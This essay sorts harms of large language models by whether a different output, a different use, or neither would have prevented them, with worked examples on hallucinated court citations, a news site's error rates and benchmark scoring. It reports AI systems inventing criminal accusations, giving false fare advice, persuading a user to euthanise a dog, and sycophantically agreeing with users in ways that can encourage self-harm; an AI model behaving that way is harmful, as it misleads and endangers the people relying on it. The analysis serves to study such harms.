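# Classifying the harms of large language models by what they depend on: the output, the use, or the technology itself

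## How a language model service works and who takes part in it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing, and people use them through services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to answer questions, draft letters, write software and summarise documents. These services have also harmed people in very different ways. A model may produce a false accusation, a company may pass off machine-written text as a person's work, and a novelist may learn that a developer trained a model on her books without asking. Sorting such harms by what each depends on requires knowing roughly how these services produce text and who makes the decisions along the way.

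### From training data to publication

An editor at a local newspaper who wants a short profile of a town councillor might type a request into a chatbot, get three paragraphs back and put them on the paper's website. This takes a few minutes, but the process that made it possible began years earlier, when other people wrote the text used to train the chatbot's language model.

Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, call those people content creators. They include news agencies, bloggers, government offices, Wikipedia contributors and anyone else whose pages end up in the training data. The developer, the organisation that designs and trains the model, decides which pages to take. Content creators can ask automated collectors to stay away by putting a notice in a file called robots.txt, and a few big publishers have negotiated licences. Sadeddine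 and colleagues cite an estimate of 250 million dollars over five years for the deal between OpenAI and News Corp. A blogger can't realistically negotiate with every developer, and she may never find out whether her posts were used, because developers rarely disclose everything they trained on.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps. Developers and the data workers they employ clean the collection, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful or private material. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it predicts badly, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of the network influence one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch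 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and penalising ones they don't. The weights then stay fixed until somebody trains the model further. They are not an archive of the original articles, but a model can retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

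An editor uses a language model through a system built around its weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model, such as GPT-5, from the system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. The provider is the organisation that makes the model available, and it is usually also the developer. It writes the pre-prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. It also chooses the filters and may add a search tool that fetches web pages and adds them to the request. Finally, the provider decides whether to keep the weights on its own servers or publish them for anyone to download. Publishing them gives up much of its control, because it can't recall the model and anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards.

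The newspaper is the operator, which means that it runs the model for a purpose and decides what happens to the text. The editor writes the prompt, receives the output (the text the model produces for one request) and can then check it, rewrite it, label it as machine-made, publish it or throw it away. An operator can also be a company that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model, or a person at home who posts an output online. Some operators make their decisions in advance. If the newspaper gave an agent, a system that can take actions with little supervision, access to its website, the profile might go live before anyone at the paper had read it, but the paper would still have decided to grant that access.

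Readers of the website decide whether to believe the profile, usually without knowing anything about the steps before it. The councillor, who makes none of the decisions, is a third party, someone affected by a model who neither runs it nor chose to interact with it. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes people in her position as especially vulnerable because they may not know that the text about them exists. The blogger whose posts went into the training data can also be a third party. Most of the 499 publicly reported incidents reviewed in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) harmed someone other than the user, though reported incidents are a skewed sample of what happens.

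The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, divides the roles a little differently. A "provider" is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The nearest term for the newspaper is "deployer", which excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who posts a chatbot's false claim about his neighbour on his personal page is therefore not a deployer under the Act, even though he has run a model and decided what to do with its text. The Act also uses the word "operator", but as a broader term that includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

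### Why the same request can give different text

A model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries according to Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

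Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next token.

Suppose the profile so far reads "In 2019 she was" and, to use invented numbers, only three words can come next: "elected" with a score of 2, "appointed" with 1 and "convicted" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. In roughly one run in eleven, the model writes that the councillor was convicted, and everything after that word builds on it. Halving the temperature lowers the probability of "convicted" to about 1.6 per cent. The loop itself has no step that checks whether she has a criminal record, although providers can train for accuracy or attach a search tool, and both help. A false or invented statement that a model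 presents as fact is called a hallucination.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that real services don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even with the temperature at zero, when the software always takes the highest-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) traces the variation to arithmetic. Computers round when they add decimals, so the order of addition can change the last digit of the result. A busy server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch. When the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, that last digit can determine which one is chosen. Another person's request, sent at the same moment, can therefore change the wording of the councillor's profile.

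Outputs can also vary for more ordinary reasons. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a provider may put a new version of the model behind the same name without announcing it. The web pages that a search tool fetches may also change from one day to the next. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run will repeat exactly if the weights, the full input, the random number generator and the numerical details of the hardware and software are all fixed, but someone who uses a provider's hosted service controls few of those things. In agents, a small difference can also grow. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer support agent that gets the same message twice may ask a clarifying question in one run and recommend handing the case to a human in the other.

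This matters for the study of harm because any output is one of many the model could have produced. When we ask whether a different output would have spared the councillor, we are asking about something that could quite easily have happened.

### Harm, risk and trigger

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as their health, money, privacy or good name. Li and colleagues use nearly the same definition, "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". If voters read about the conviction and think less of the councillor, the profile has harmed her even if she never sees it. She is unharmed if the editor deletes the claim.

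The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Safety work has long distinguished risk from harm, and Derczynski and colleagues explain the difference with household bleach. The bottle under the sink is a hazard, something with the potential to hurt. The chemical burn is the harm. The risk is how likely the burn is and how bad it would be, which depends on where the bottle stands and who lives in the house. The risk from a model's tendency to invent facts also depends on the circumstances. Derczynski and colleagues rate it as perhaps high when somebody asks for political information and low when somebody is writing fiction.

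People disagree about which interests count, most sharply at the start of the chain. Sadeddine and colleagues hold that content creators lose out when a provider earns money from a service that depends on their work but pays them nothing, except under licensing deals. Bowman (2026), in the essay *Against Vibes Part 2*, doubts that training has cost book publishers much and asks who is harmed if a model reproduces freely licensed source code. The dispute depends on whether a writer has an interest in controlling her work even when its use costs her nothing, which an account of how models work cannot settle.

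A trigger is the condition whose change would have prevented the harm. For the councillor one such condition is the word "convicted". (The word has another use in this field: AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents, applies "trigger" to the incident itself.)

### Four ways to sort the same harm

The councillor's case can be classified in several ways, and the best one depends on who is asking. A lawyer will probably want to know the type of harm. Here the harm is to reputation, so defamation law applies and privacy law may not. Someone who has to warn or compensate people will classify the case by victim, and will notice that this victim has no account with the provider and no contract with the newspaper.

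An engineer or auditor may prefer to sort harms by stage, to see where in the process to put a check. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) divides harms by whether they arise before, during or after development. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for assigning accountability, has five groups: harms from building the model, harms in what it generates, misuse, effects on society, and errors in professional settings where the model's output replaces human judgement.

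Sorting harms by trigger shows what would have had to be different to prevent them. It often gives the same result as sorting by stage, but not always. *LAAF* correctly places the leaking of private training data among the harms that originate in building the model. But if a model has memorised somebody's phone number, nobody can read it until an output contains it, so a different output would have prevented the leak.

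Harms fall into three classes according to what triggers them. An output-dependent harm is one that a different output would have prevented, with the use unchanged. If the model had produced "elected", the newspaper could have published the profile exactly as it did without damaging the councillor's good name. A usage-dependent harm is one that a different use of the same output would have prevented. If the paper runs an accurate profile under the name of a reporter who doesn't exist, it deceives readers about who wrote it, and an honest byline would prevent that. An always-present problem remains under every feasible output and every way of using it. If the developer took the blogger's posts without her consent, rewording or labelling the profile would not change that.

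Some harms have more than one cause. An editor who checked the facts would also have prevented the harm to the councillor, so the false word and the unchecked publication were both necessary for it and are joint causes. The division needs a formal test because of such cases.

The division is a way of sorting harms, not an established standard, and no source appears to state it in exactly these terms. Derczynski and colleagues come closest. They observe that some text does harm simply by being read, while other text does harm only in a particular setting, such as a plausible falsehood that somebody presents as true. Their cards describe the risks of generated text, so the taking of training data has no obvious place in them. Anwar and colleagues (2024), quoted in the online catalogue PromptRiskDB, likewise separate harms caused by a model's own flaws from harms caused by improper use. Bowman's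 essay contains something like all three categories. Bowman treats poor output as a technical failing, blames whoever chooses to use that output where it does damage, and separates both from the harms of the AI industry, which "do not go away if you stop using generative models". However, Bowman attributes those last harms to the companies and their power, and explicitly not to the technology.

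## A test for what a harm depends on

In the councillor's case, the false word and its unchecked publication together caused the harm. To find out whether a harm depended on the text, the operator's conduct or both, one has to imagine changing each separately, because changing them together wouldn't show which mattered.

### Two changes, made one at a time

The test begins with a harm that somebody has already suffered, and it has two steps:

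1. Hold the use fixed and change the output. Imagine that the operator did exactly what it did, but with a different text that the system could feasibly have produced. Would the harm still have happened?
2. Hold the output fixed and change the use. Imagine the original text, word for word, and an operator that did something else with it. Would the harm still have happened?

Let $H(o,u)$ equal 1 if output $o$, put to use $u$, leads to the harm, and 0 if it doesn't. The harm occurred with output $o_0$ and use $u_0$, so $H(o_0,u_0)=1$. The harm is output-dependent if $H(o,u_0)=0$ for some feasible output $o$, and usage-dependent if $H(o_0,u)=0$ for some feasible use $u$.

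A use is anything the operator does with an existing text, including leaving it unpublished, checking it, or labelling it honestly. Never running the model doesn't count, because then there is no output to hold fixed. Counting it would also make the second step too easy to pass. Every harm done by an output would be classed as usage-dependent, because nobody would suffer from anything a chatbot wrote if nobody had opened the chatbot.

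The two answers give four cells, here with one example each:

| | A different use would have prevented it | No different use would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| **A different output would have prevented it** | Both (joint causes): a newspaper publishes a chatbot's false claim that a councillor has a conviction | Output only: a man asks a chatbot to improve his cover letter and gets a string of insults |
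| **No different output would have prevented it** | Use only: a newspaper runs an accurate generated profile under the name of a reporter who doesn't exist | Neither (always-present): a developer trains a model on people's videos without their permission |

A harm with joint causes is both output-dependent and usage-dependent, so those two classes overlap.

The man with the cover letter is his own operator. The insults hurt him as he reads them, and nothing he does with the text afterwards can undo that. Few harms are this simple, since most texts do damage only when somebody acts on them. In one incident that Li and colleagues reviewed, a chatbot convinced its user to euthanise a dog. They did not know whether the decision was wrong, but assumed for their analysis that it was. If it was, either a different reply or a second opinion from a vet would have saved the dog, so the harm has joint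 causes.

The example of the videos is real. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a set of slides by Li and Bickersteth on the same research, describes how OpenAI transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos without permission to train GPT-4. OpenAI reportedly believed this was fair use. If OpenAI wronged the people who made the videos, no answer from GPT-4 or decision by an operator can reverse that.

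A harm must pass two more checks before it counts as always-present. First, it has to remain when the output and the use change together, because changing both can occasionally prevent a harm that changing either one alone would not. Second, it must be a harm that would not have happened without the model. If the councillor breaks her leg on the stairs of the town hall, no output and no use of it would have prevented the fall, but the fall has nothing to do with language models. It is therefore useful to compare against a world in which nobody built or ran the model, even though that world isn't one of the alternative uses.

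### A news site with 10,000 articles

Suppose a news site generates 10,000 articles with a language model, and 1 per cent of them, or 100, falsely accuse a named person of something. The site's reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, so it publishes 20. The example is plausible. In June 2026 Josh Richman reported on Techdirt that a site called News-USA Today had, within two months, quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

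With $N$ articles, an error rate $e$ and a share $r$ of errors that review catches, the number of false accusations the site publishes is

$$F = N \times e \times (1-r) = 10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 = 20.$$

Halving the model's error rate would leave 10 errors, and improving review to catch 95 per cent of errors would leave 5. Doing both would leave an average of 2.5 per batch.

How much credit the model and the reviewers each get for the drop from 20 accusations to 2.5 depends on which the site improves first. If it upgrades the model first, the count falls from 20 to 10, and better review then lowers it to 2.5, so the model gets credit for preventing 10 accusations and the reviewers for 7.5. If it improves review first, the reviewers get credit for 15 and the model for only 2.5. The total is 17.5 either way, but credit for 7.5 shifts between the two because either improvement alone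 would have prevented those accusations. Averaging over the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives the model 6.25 and the reviewers 11.25. This split is a convention for sharing credit and can't be tested against the site's records.

Ratios do not depend on the order in which the two changes are counted. The new model halves the number of false accusations and the better review cuts it to a quarter, whichever is counted first. A supplier's claim that its model "prevented 10 false accusations" therefore depends on the order of counting, unlike a claim that the model halved them.

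This assumes that the reviewers work equally well whatever the model gives them, which may be too optimistic. In *Caveat Lector*, a paper on language models in legal practice, Mik (2024) argued that fluent and plausible text discourages people from verifying it. Her account of what models can do is out of date, but her point about readers doesn't depend on it and may matter more as models improve. If reviewers relaxed because errors had become rarer, and caught 60 per cent instead of 80, the site would publish 40 per cent of 50 accusations, or 20, the same number as before the model improved.

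Neither measure reduces the harm done by building the model. If the developer trained it on a novelist's books without asking her, she is no better off when the site publishes no false accusations than when it publishes 20. The developer has also already used the electricity for training.

### One false sentence and an error rate

Each false accusation on the news site is output-dependent, because the model could feasibly have produced an article without it. Producing all 10,000 articles without any false accusations was possible in principle, but not feasible with that model. If each article has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a false accusation, the chance that none does is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about 2 in $10^{44}$. Even with the better model and the better review, the site has only about an 8 per cent chance of publishing no false accusations.

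So the test applies directly to a false sentence, which is an event. An error rate needs different treatment because it is a property of the system, meaning the model together with its tools, the requests it gets and the people who check its work. Rewording one article doesn't lower it. The rate is a risk rather than a harm, since particular accusations are what hurt people. A given rate is also not an always-present problem, because a provider can train a more accurate model and an operator can check more. But any rate above zero will produce some harm if the site publishes enough.

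For this reason, people who argue about AI errors are often talking about different things. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a hospital whose software finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors do, but misses one patient's operable tumour. The patient dies, and the family says that a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital answers that using the software is the best policy, and that one should compare the death only with what could have happened under that policy. The family is right about this patient's death, and the hospital may well be right that using the software leads to fewer such deaths overall.

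A rate is also a poor guide to any single event. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, even though these tools looked up sources before answering. Those figures describe older tools. Up-to-date figures would help a law firm plan how much checking to do, but a client couldn't tell from them whether a particular brief contains an invented case.

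### Which alternatives count

Both steps of the test refer to feasible alternatives, and a careless choice of alternatives can produce almost any answer. Philosophers have had the same trouble with harm in general. The two-step test roughly follows the counterfactual account, which says that an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called the attempts to define harm "a mess" and proposed replacing the notion. One of his two main complaints is that the counterfactual account doesn't distinguish harming somebody from merely failing to benefit them.

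In the standard example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it is odd to say that Batman harmed him. Similarly, the councillor would have been better off with a profile that praised her, but a dull, accurate one does her no harm. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a default, a level of well-being that the person could expect. An event harms a person only if it causes an outcome that is worse than some alternative and also below the default. For the councillor, the default is presumably a profile without falsehoods about her. For a blogger whose posts a developer used in training, people disagree about whether the default includes being asked, so they disagree about whether the blogger was harmed. The test can't settle that disagreement, because it sorts harms that have already been established.

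The list of alternatives matters just as much. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, while its driver, Bob, would have 10 seconds to react to an alert. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer considers two options, the fence and a much worse collision, and concludes that the car did the best it could. Bob adds a third, saying that if the car had alerted him, he would have steered round the obstacle unhurt. Both sides can use the same definition of harm and the same facts about the road and still disagree, because they compare the crash with different alternatives.

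A feasible output should do the job that the operator asked for. A model can always produce nothing, and a blank output would prevent any harm that comes from using a text, such as a newspaper publishing it under a fake byline. If blank outputs counted as feasible, all of these harms would depend on the output too, and the "use only" cell would be empty. A feasible output should also be within reach of the provider's methods at the time. This includes outputs that better training or a search tool would make possible, but not those that would require a model that never makes mistakes.

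The rule for refusals is slightly different, because a refusal is a feasible output only if the system has what it needs to recognise the problem. If someone asks for an article accusing a neighbour of theft, and the request makes clear that the neighbour is innocent, the system can refuse, so the harm depends on both the output and the use. If a fraudster asks for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, the system couldn't refuse without also refusing honest businesses, so the harm depends on the use alone.

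A use is feasible if the operator could have chosen it with what it knew at the time, so the man who asked for help with his cover letter can't be expected to have deleted the reply unread. Professional duties help to set the standard. In *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, judges in England held that lawyers must check research done with AI, just as they are responsible for checking a trainee's work when they rely on it. A lawyer would therefore struggle to call such a check infeasible. The news site has a somewhat better excuse, because half an hour of checking per article would take 5,000 hours, roughly a year's work for three people. But it could also publish fewer articles, which counts as a different use of the texts it has.

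Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a rival approach that would avoid open-ended lists of alternatives by comparing what someone did with a default action, such as following clinical guidelines. They consider the definition by Beckers and colleagues too permissive because they think an action can be an actual cause of a bad outcome without being harmful. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. The doctor took the default action, so on the rival account there was no harm, although the drug clearly left the patient worse off.

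For sorting the harms of language models, the permissive approach seems preferable. If the default were a model of ordinary accuracy and an editor who checks as much as editors usually do, the councillor might not count as harmed, even though a conviction was falsely attributed to her. The drawback of the permissive approach is that many harms will pass the test for dependence even though nobody did anything wrong. Calling a harm output-dependent means that a different output would have prevented it, and does not by itself blame the provider.

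### When another text would have done the same damage

If the chatbot had not written that the councillor was convicted in 2019, it might have written that she was arrested, or that she resigned over a fraud, and the damage would have been much the same. The harm is still output-dependent, because the test requires only one feasible output that would have been harmless. But these other harmful outputs suggest that dependence comes in degrees. With the invented probabilities used earlier for the next word, rerunning the request would have given a harmless text about 91 per cent of the time. If the false story were widespread in the training data, the figure might be 5 per cent. The harm is output-dependent in both cases, but rerunning the request would be a sensible precaution only in the first.

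A harder problem arises when something else would have caused the same harm. Philosophers call this preemption, and it is Bradley's other main complaint about the counterfactual account. In his example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him and he would have been no better off, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by keeping some facts as they actually were while changing the suspected cause. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman, so if we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives.

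The two-step test uses the same device. Its first step changes the output but holds the use fixed at what the editor actually did, which was to publish the text as it came. Suppose she had heard a rumour about the councillor's conviction and would have typed it in herself if the chatbot had left it out. If she had instead published a harmless text as it came, the councillor's reputation would be unharmed, so the harm depends on the output. If we let the use change with the output, the rumour would appear anyway, and the chatbot's false sentence would seem to have made no difference.

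Holding things fixed does not help with overdetermination, where two causes both operate and either would have been enough. Suppose that two local newspapers use the same chatbot, get the same false claim, and publish it on the same morning. If either had printed the truth, the other would still have ruined the councillor's reputation. Taken one at a time, neither paper's output nor its use of that output would pass the test, and the harm would wrongly be classified as an always-present problem. Under the definition used by Beckers and colleagues, the two publications together are the cause and each is part of it. The test can likewise be fixed by changing both papers' outputs at once. This is a realistic change, because both outputs came from one model and one correction by the provider might have fixed them. Another option is to describe the harm more narrowly, as the opinion that each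 paper's own readers formed of her.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings with invented citations raise nearly all these difficulties at once. A lawyer asks a model for help with a legal argument, the model supplies precedents that don't exist, and the lawyer files them. Li and Bickersteth list one such case, a motion by a Colorado lawyer who used ChatGPT, under two causes, "hallucination" and "improper use".

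A more recent case is much better documented. In July 2026 the High Court in London dismissed two people's appeals against extradition in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026). The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, acted for the Romanian courts. In June 2025 it had filed a document citing two cases that don't exist, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, as proof that judges still followed an older ruling. Nine days later a junior barrister repeated both citations in a second document. Nobody had noticed the problem by September, when the court gave permission for the appeals. In February 2026, a week before the hearing, the appellants' lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases. The junior barrister had raised the same problem with the CPS shortly before.

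The CPS told the court that the citations probably came from generative AI. It accepted that AI may have been the "immediate source" of the error, but called the lawyer's failure to check the document its "operative cause". The two-step test does not support this ranking. The document would have been sound if the lawyer had looked up the two names, or if the output had contained genuine precedents, even with no check. Such an output was feasible, because one of the lower-court judges had cited a real case on the same point. The error therefore depended on both the false citations and the failure to check them, and who should answer for a joint cause is a separate question. There was also more than one use, since the lawyer filed the citations and the barrister then copied them into a second document. A check by the barrister would have kept them out of that document but not the first.

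The test's result also depends on which harm is being tested. The two appellants lost, but the judge found that the invented cases had no effect on the argument or the judgment, because they were discovered before the hearing. The extradition orders would therefore have stood even if nobody had run the model, so they depended on neither the output nor its use. The hours that lawyers wasted searching for the non-existent cases, and the embarrassment to the CPS, depended on both the output and its use.

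*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports a challenge to the CPS's decision to continue prosecuting a child. The prosecutor's written record relied three times on *R v J*, a case that doesn't exist. She said she had meant a different, real case. The court did not explain how the name got into the record. *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a *Guardian* report that an AI search summary may have supplied it. The judges called the episode unsatisfactory but held that it made no difference, because the legal principles in the record were right whatever their source. So even if a model did invent *R v J*, the child would have faced the same prosecution had the citation been correct.

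These cases also show that we can learn little about a rate from one event. After the extradition case, CPS managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer, found no similar problem, and concluded that the risk of a repeat was low. That result is reassuring, but if the 78 cases were a random sample, it would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 4 per cent. The review also covered only one lawyer, and the rate across the whole organisation is what matters to the courts.

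How much a check would catch depends on the kind of error. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights described submissions that cited non-existent cases, made-up paragraphs of real judgments, and real judgments that contradicted the lawyer's argument (*Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants*, 2026). It found that a cursory look at its case-law database would have exposed many of the errors. A name search is enough to expose an invented case, but somebody has to read a real judgment to find out that it says the opposite of what a lawyer claims. A firm that only looks up names might catch nearly all the invented cases and very few of the misdescribed ones. Researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions lists the two kinds of error separately.

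That database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025. The total has more than tripled in eleven months, but the number of new cases per quarter is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. More than halfway through the fourth quarter he had logged 117, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though courts and researchers may add more later. He thinks the numbers are small, all things considered, and credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

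He may be right, but the count can't establish it. The count resembles $F$ in the news-site example, the errors that got past review, except that it leaves out errors no court wrote about. $F$ would fall if models invented fewer cases, if lawyers checked more, or if fewer lawyers used AI, though the last seems unlikely. To tell whether models or checking had improved, we would need to know how many invented citations lawyers delete before filing, and court decisions don't record those.

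## Harms that depend on what the model says

The false accusations on the news site hurt people because they were false, and a more accurate model would have produced fewer of them. But accuracy doesn't help with every harmful output. Correct instructions for making a poison are more dangerous than garbled ones, and an insult may contain no factual claim.

### When the text is false

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT for information about himself and got a made-up story in which he had murdered his children. ChatGPT also put an American law professor on a list of scholars who had sexually harassed someone, and cited a *Washington Post* report that didn't exist.

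Bad advice usually does harm only when somebody follows it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a discount after his flight. A correct reply would have prevented the problem. Reading the airline's full policy might have too, but it is reasonable for a customer to believe an airline about its own fares. Similarly, a wrong drug dose does harm when a patient takes it, though that harm may be permanent. Invented precedents do harm when lawyers file them in court.

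A model may recommend a nonexistent software package (a ready-made piece of code) to a programmer. Trying to install it usually fails, but an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

### When the text is true, or makes no claim

If a model reproduces someone's private phone number from its training data, the output is harmful because the number is correct. A system with a search tool can cause similar harm without memorising anything, by combining a person's employer, street and gym schedule from public pages into a profile that a stalker could use.

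Dangerous instructions are worse when they are correct. A textbook explanation of how a toxin affects the nerves gives a poisoner little help, while a working production method gives a lot, so a model could often avoid the harm by giving only the general explanation. Somebody must also act on the text for the harm to occur, but a provider can't leave prevention to a user who wants to poison people. This danger grows as models improve. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, questions about biology and chemistry trigger a fallback to another model in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but not in Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less dangerous in those areas.

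Demeaning text can do harm without anyone acting on it. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what an utterance does, such as asking for the salt, from its effects, such as somebody passing it. They define a demeaning output as one that disempowers a social group by marking it as different from others, for example by calling bisexual people "messed up". Some effects occur as soon as the system generates the text, as when a reader immediately feels insulted, and others follow later.

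Text that encourages self-harm is similarly hard to put to a better use. Someone in despair may act within minutes of reading a reply, and it would be unreasonable to assume he could easily have ignored it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them, so post-training on human ratings can make replies that encourage self-harm more likely. A tendency to agree does little damage when someone asks about the color of a sofa, but it is dangerous when someone writes that his family would be better off without him.

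### Why models state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation of hallucination in two parts, one for pre-training and one for post-training. It first shows that a model should produce some errors even if its training text contains none.

The argument compares producing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. Any model can sort the pile by a simple rule, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also produce errors:

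$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{sorting error rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. For a birthday the ratio is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration as the gap between the share of the model's own text that is above the cut-off and the share of the training text that is. Pre-training tends to make this gap small, because a model with a large gap could predict the training text better by scaling the probabilities of statements above the cut-off up or down.

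A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pre-training. This reasoning draws on a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the facts that appear once to estimate how many never appear. Capital cities appear often in the training data, so models rarely get them wrong.

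Facts that appear only once in the training data can't explain every hallucination. Models often invent references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A poor representation also explains why DeepSeek-V3, which processes tokens rather than letters, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

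Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and the other gave only partial credit.

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right about a date. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess is worth 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" is worth 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, the guess is worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so declining is better. When a wrong answer loses $L$ points, guessing is better than declining only if the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9.

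OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives scores from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. The older model scores higher on accuracy despite making nearly three times as many errors. Deducting even a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the ranking.

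In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scoring also makes a remedy for wrong answers look bad. Four leading models answered each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, judged whether their two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, this check cut wrong answers from about 28 per cent to 9, but correct answers also fell, from 71 per cent to 61. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject the check, but it improved all four models' scores when each error lost a point.

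One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when little is at stake and decline when an error would be serious. An invented meaning for an acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. But stating the penalty isn't enough. When the penalty was 3 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

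The experiment shows that accuracy scoring discourages a useful remedy, but it does not show how far hallucination would fall if scoring changed, because nobody trained a model under the new rules. GPT-5-thinking-mini's results also suggest that a provider can cut errors sharply under the current rules if it accepts a slightly lower accuracy score. Human ratings, like benchmarks, can encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and systems trained on those ratings learn to favour confident answers too.

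### What the impossibility results prove

Several mathematical results seem to show that hallucination is unavoidable, but they are much too narrow to show that every false statement is. If every false statement were unavoidable, none would be output-dependent, because the model could not have given an error-free output instead.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the best-known theorems on hallucination, which come from Xu and colleagues (2024). They proved that for any collection of models that a computer could list, there is some set of correct answers on which every one of those models errs infinitely often. The basic idea is to number the models and then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which makes every model wrong about at least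 one question.

The theorem depends on being free to choose the facts after seeing the models, but real facts, such as the councillor's past, aren't chosen to make a model fail. It also counts any response other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable because a model can decline to answer. Infinitely many errors can also be rare, since they might all occur on questions longer than anyone would ever type. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination negligible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* infers that, if the theorem is correct, the practical target is to manage and disclose hallucinations, not eliminate them. That may be good advice, but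 the theorem only weakly supports it.

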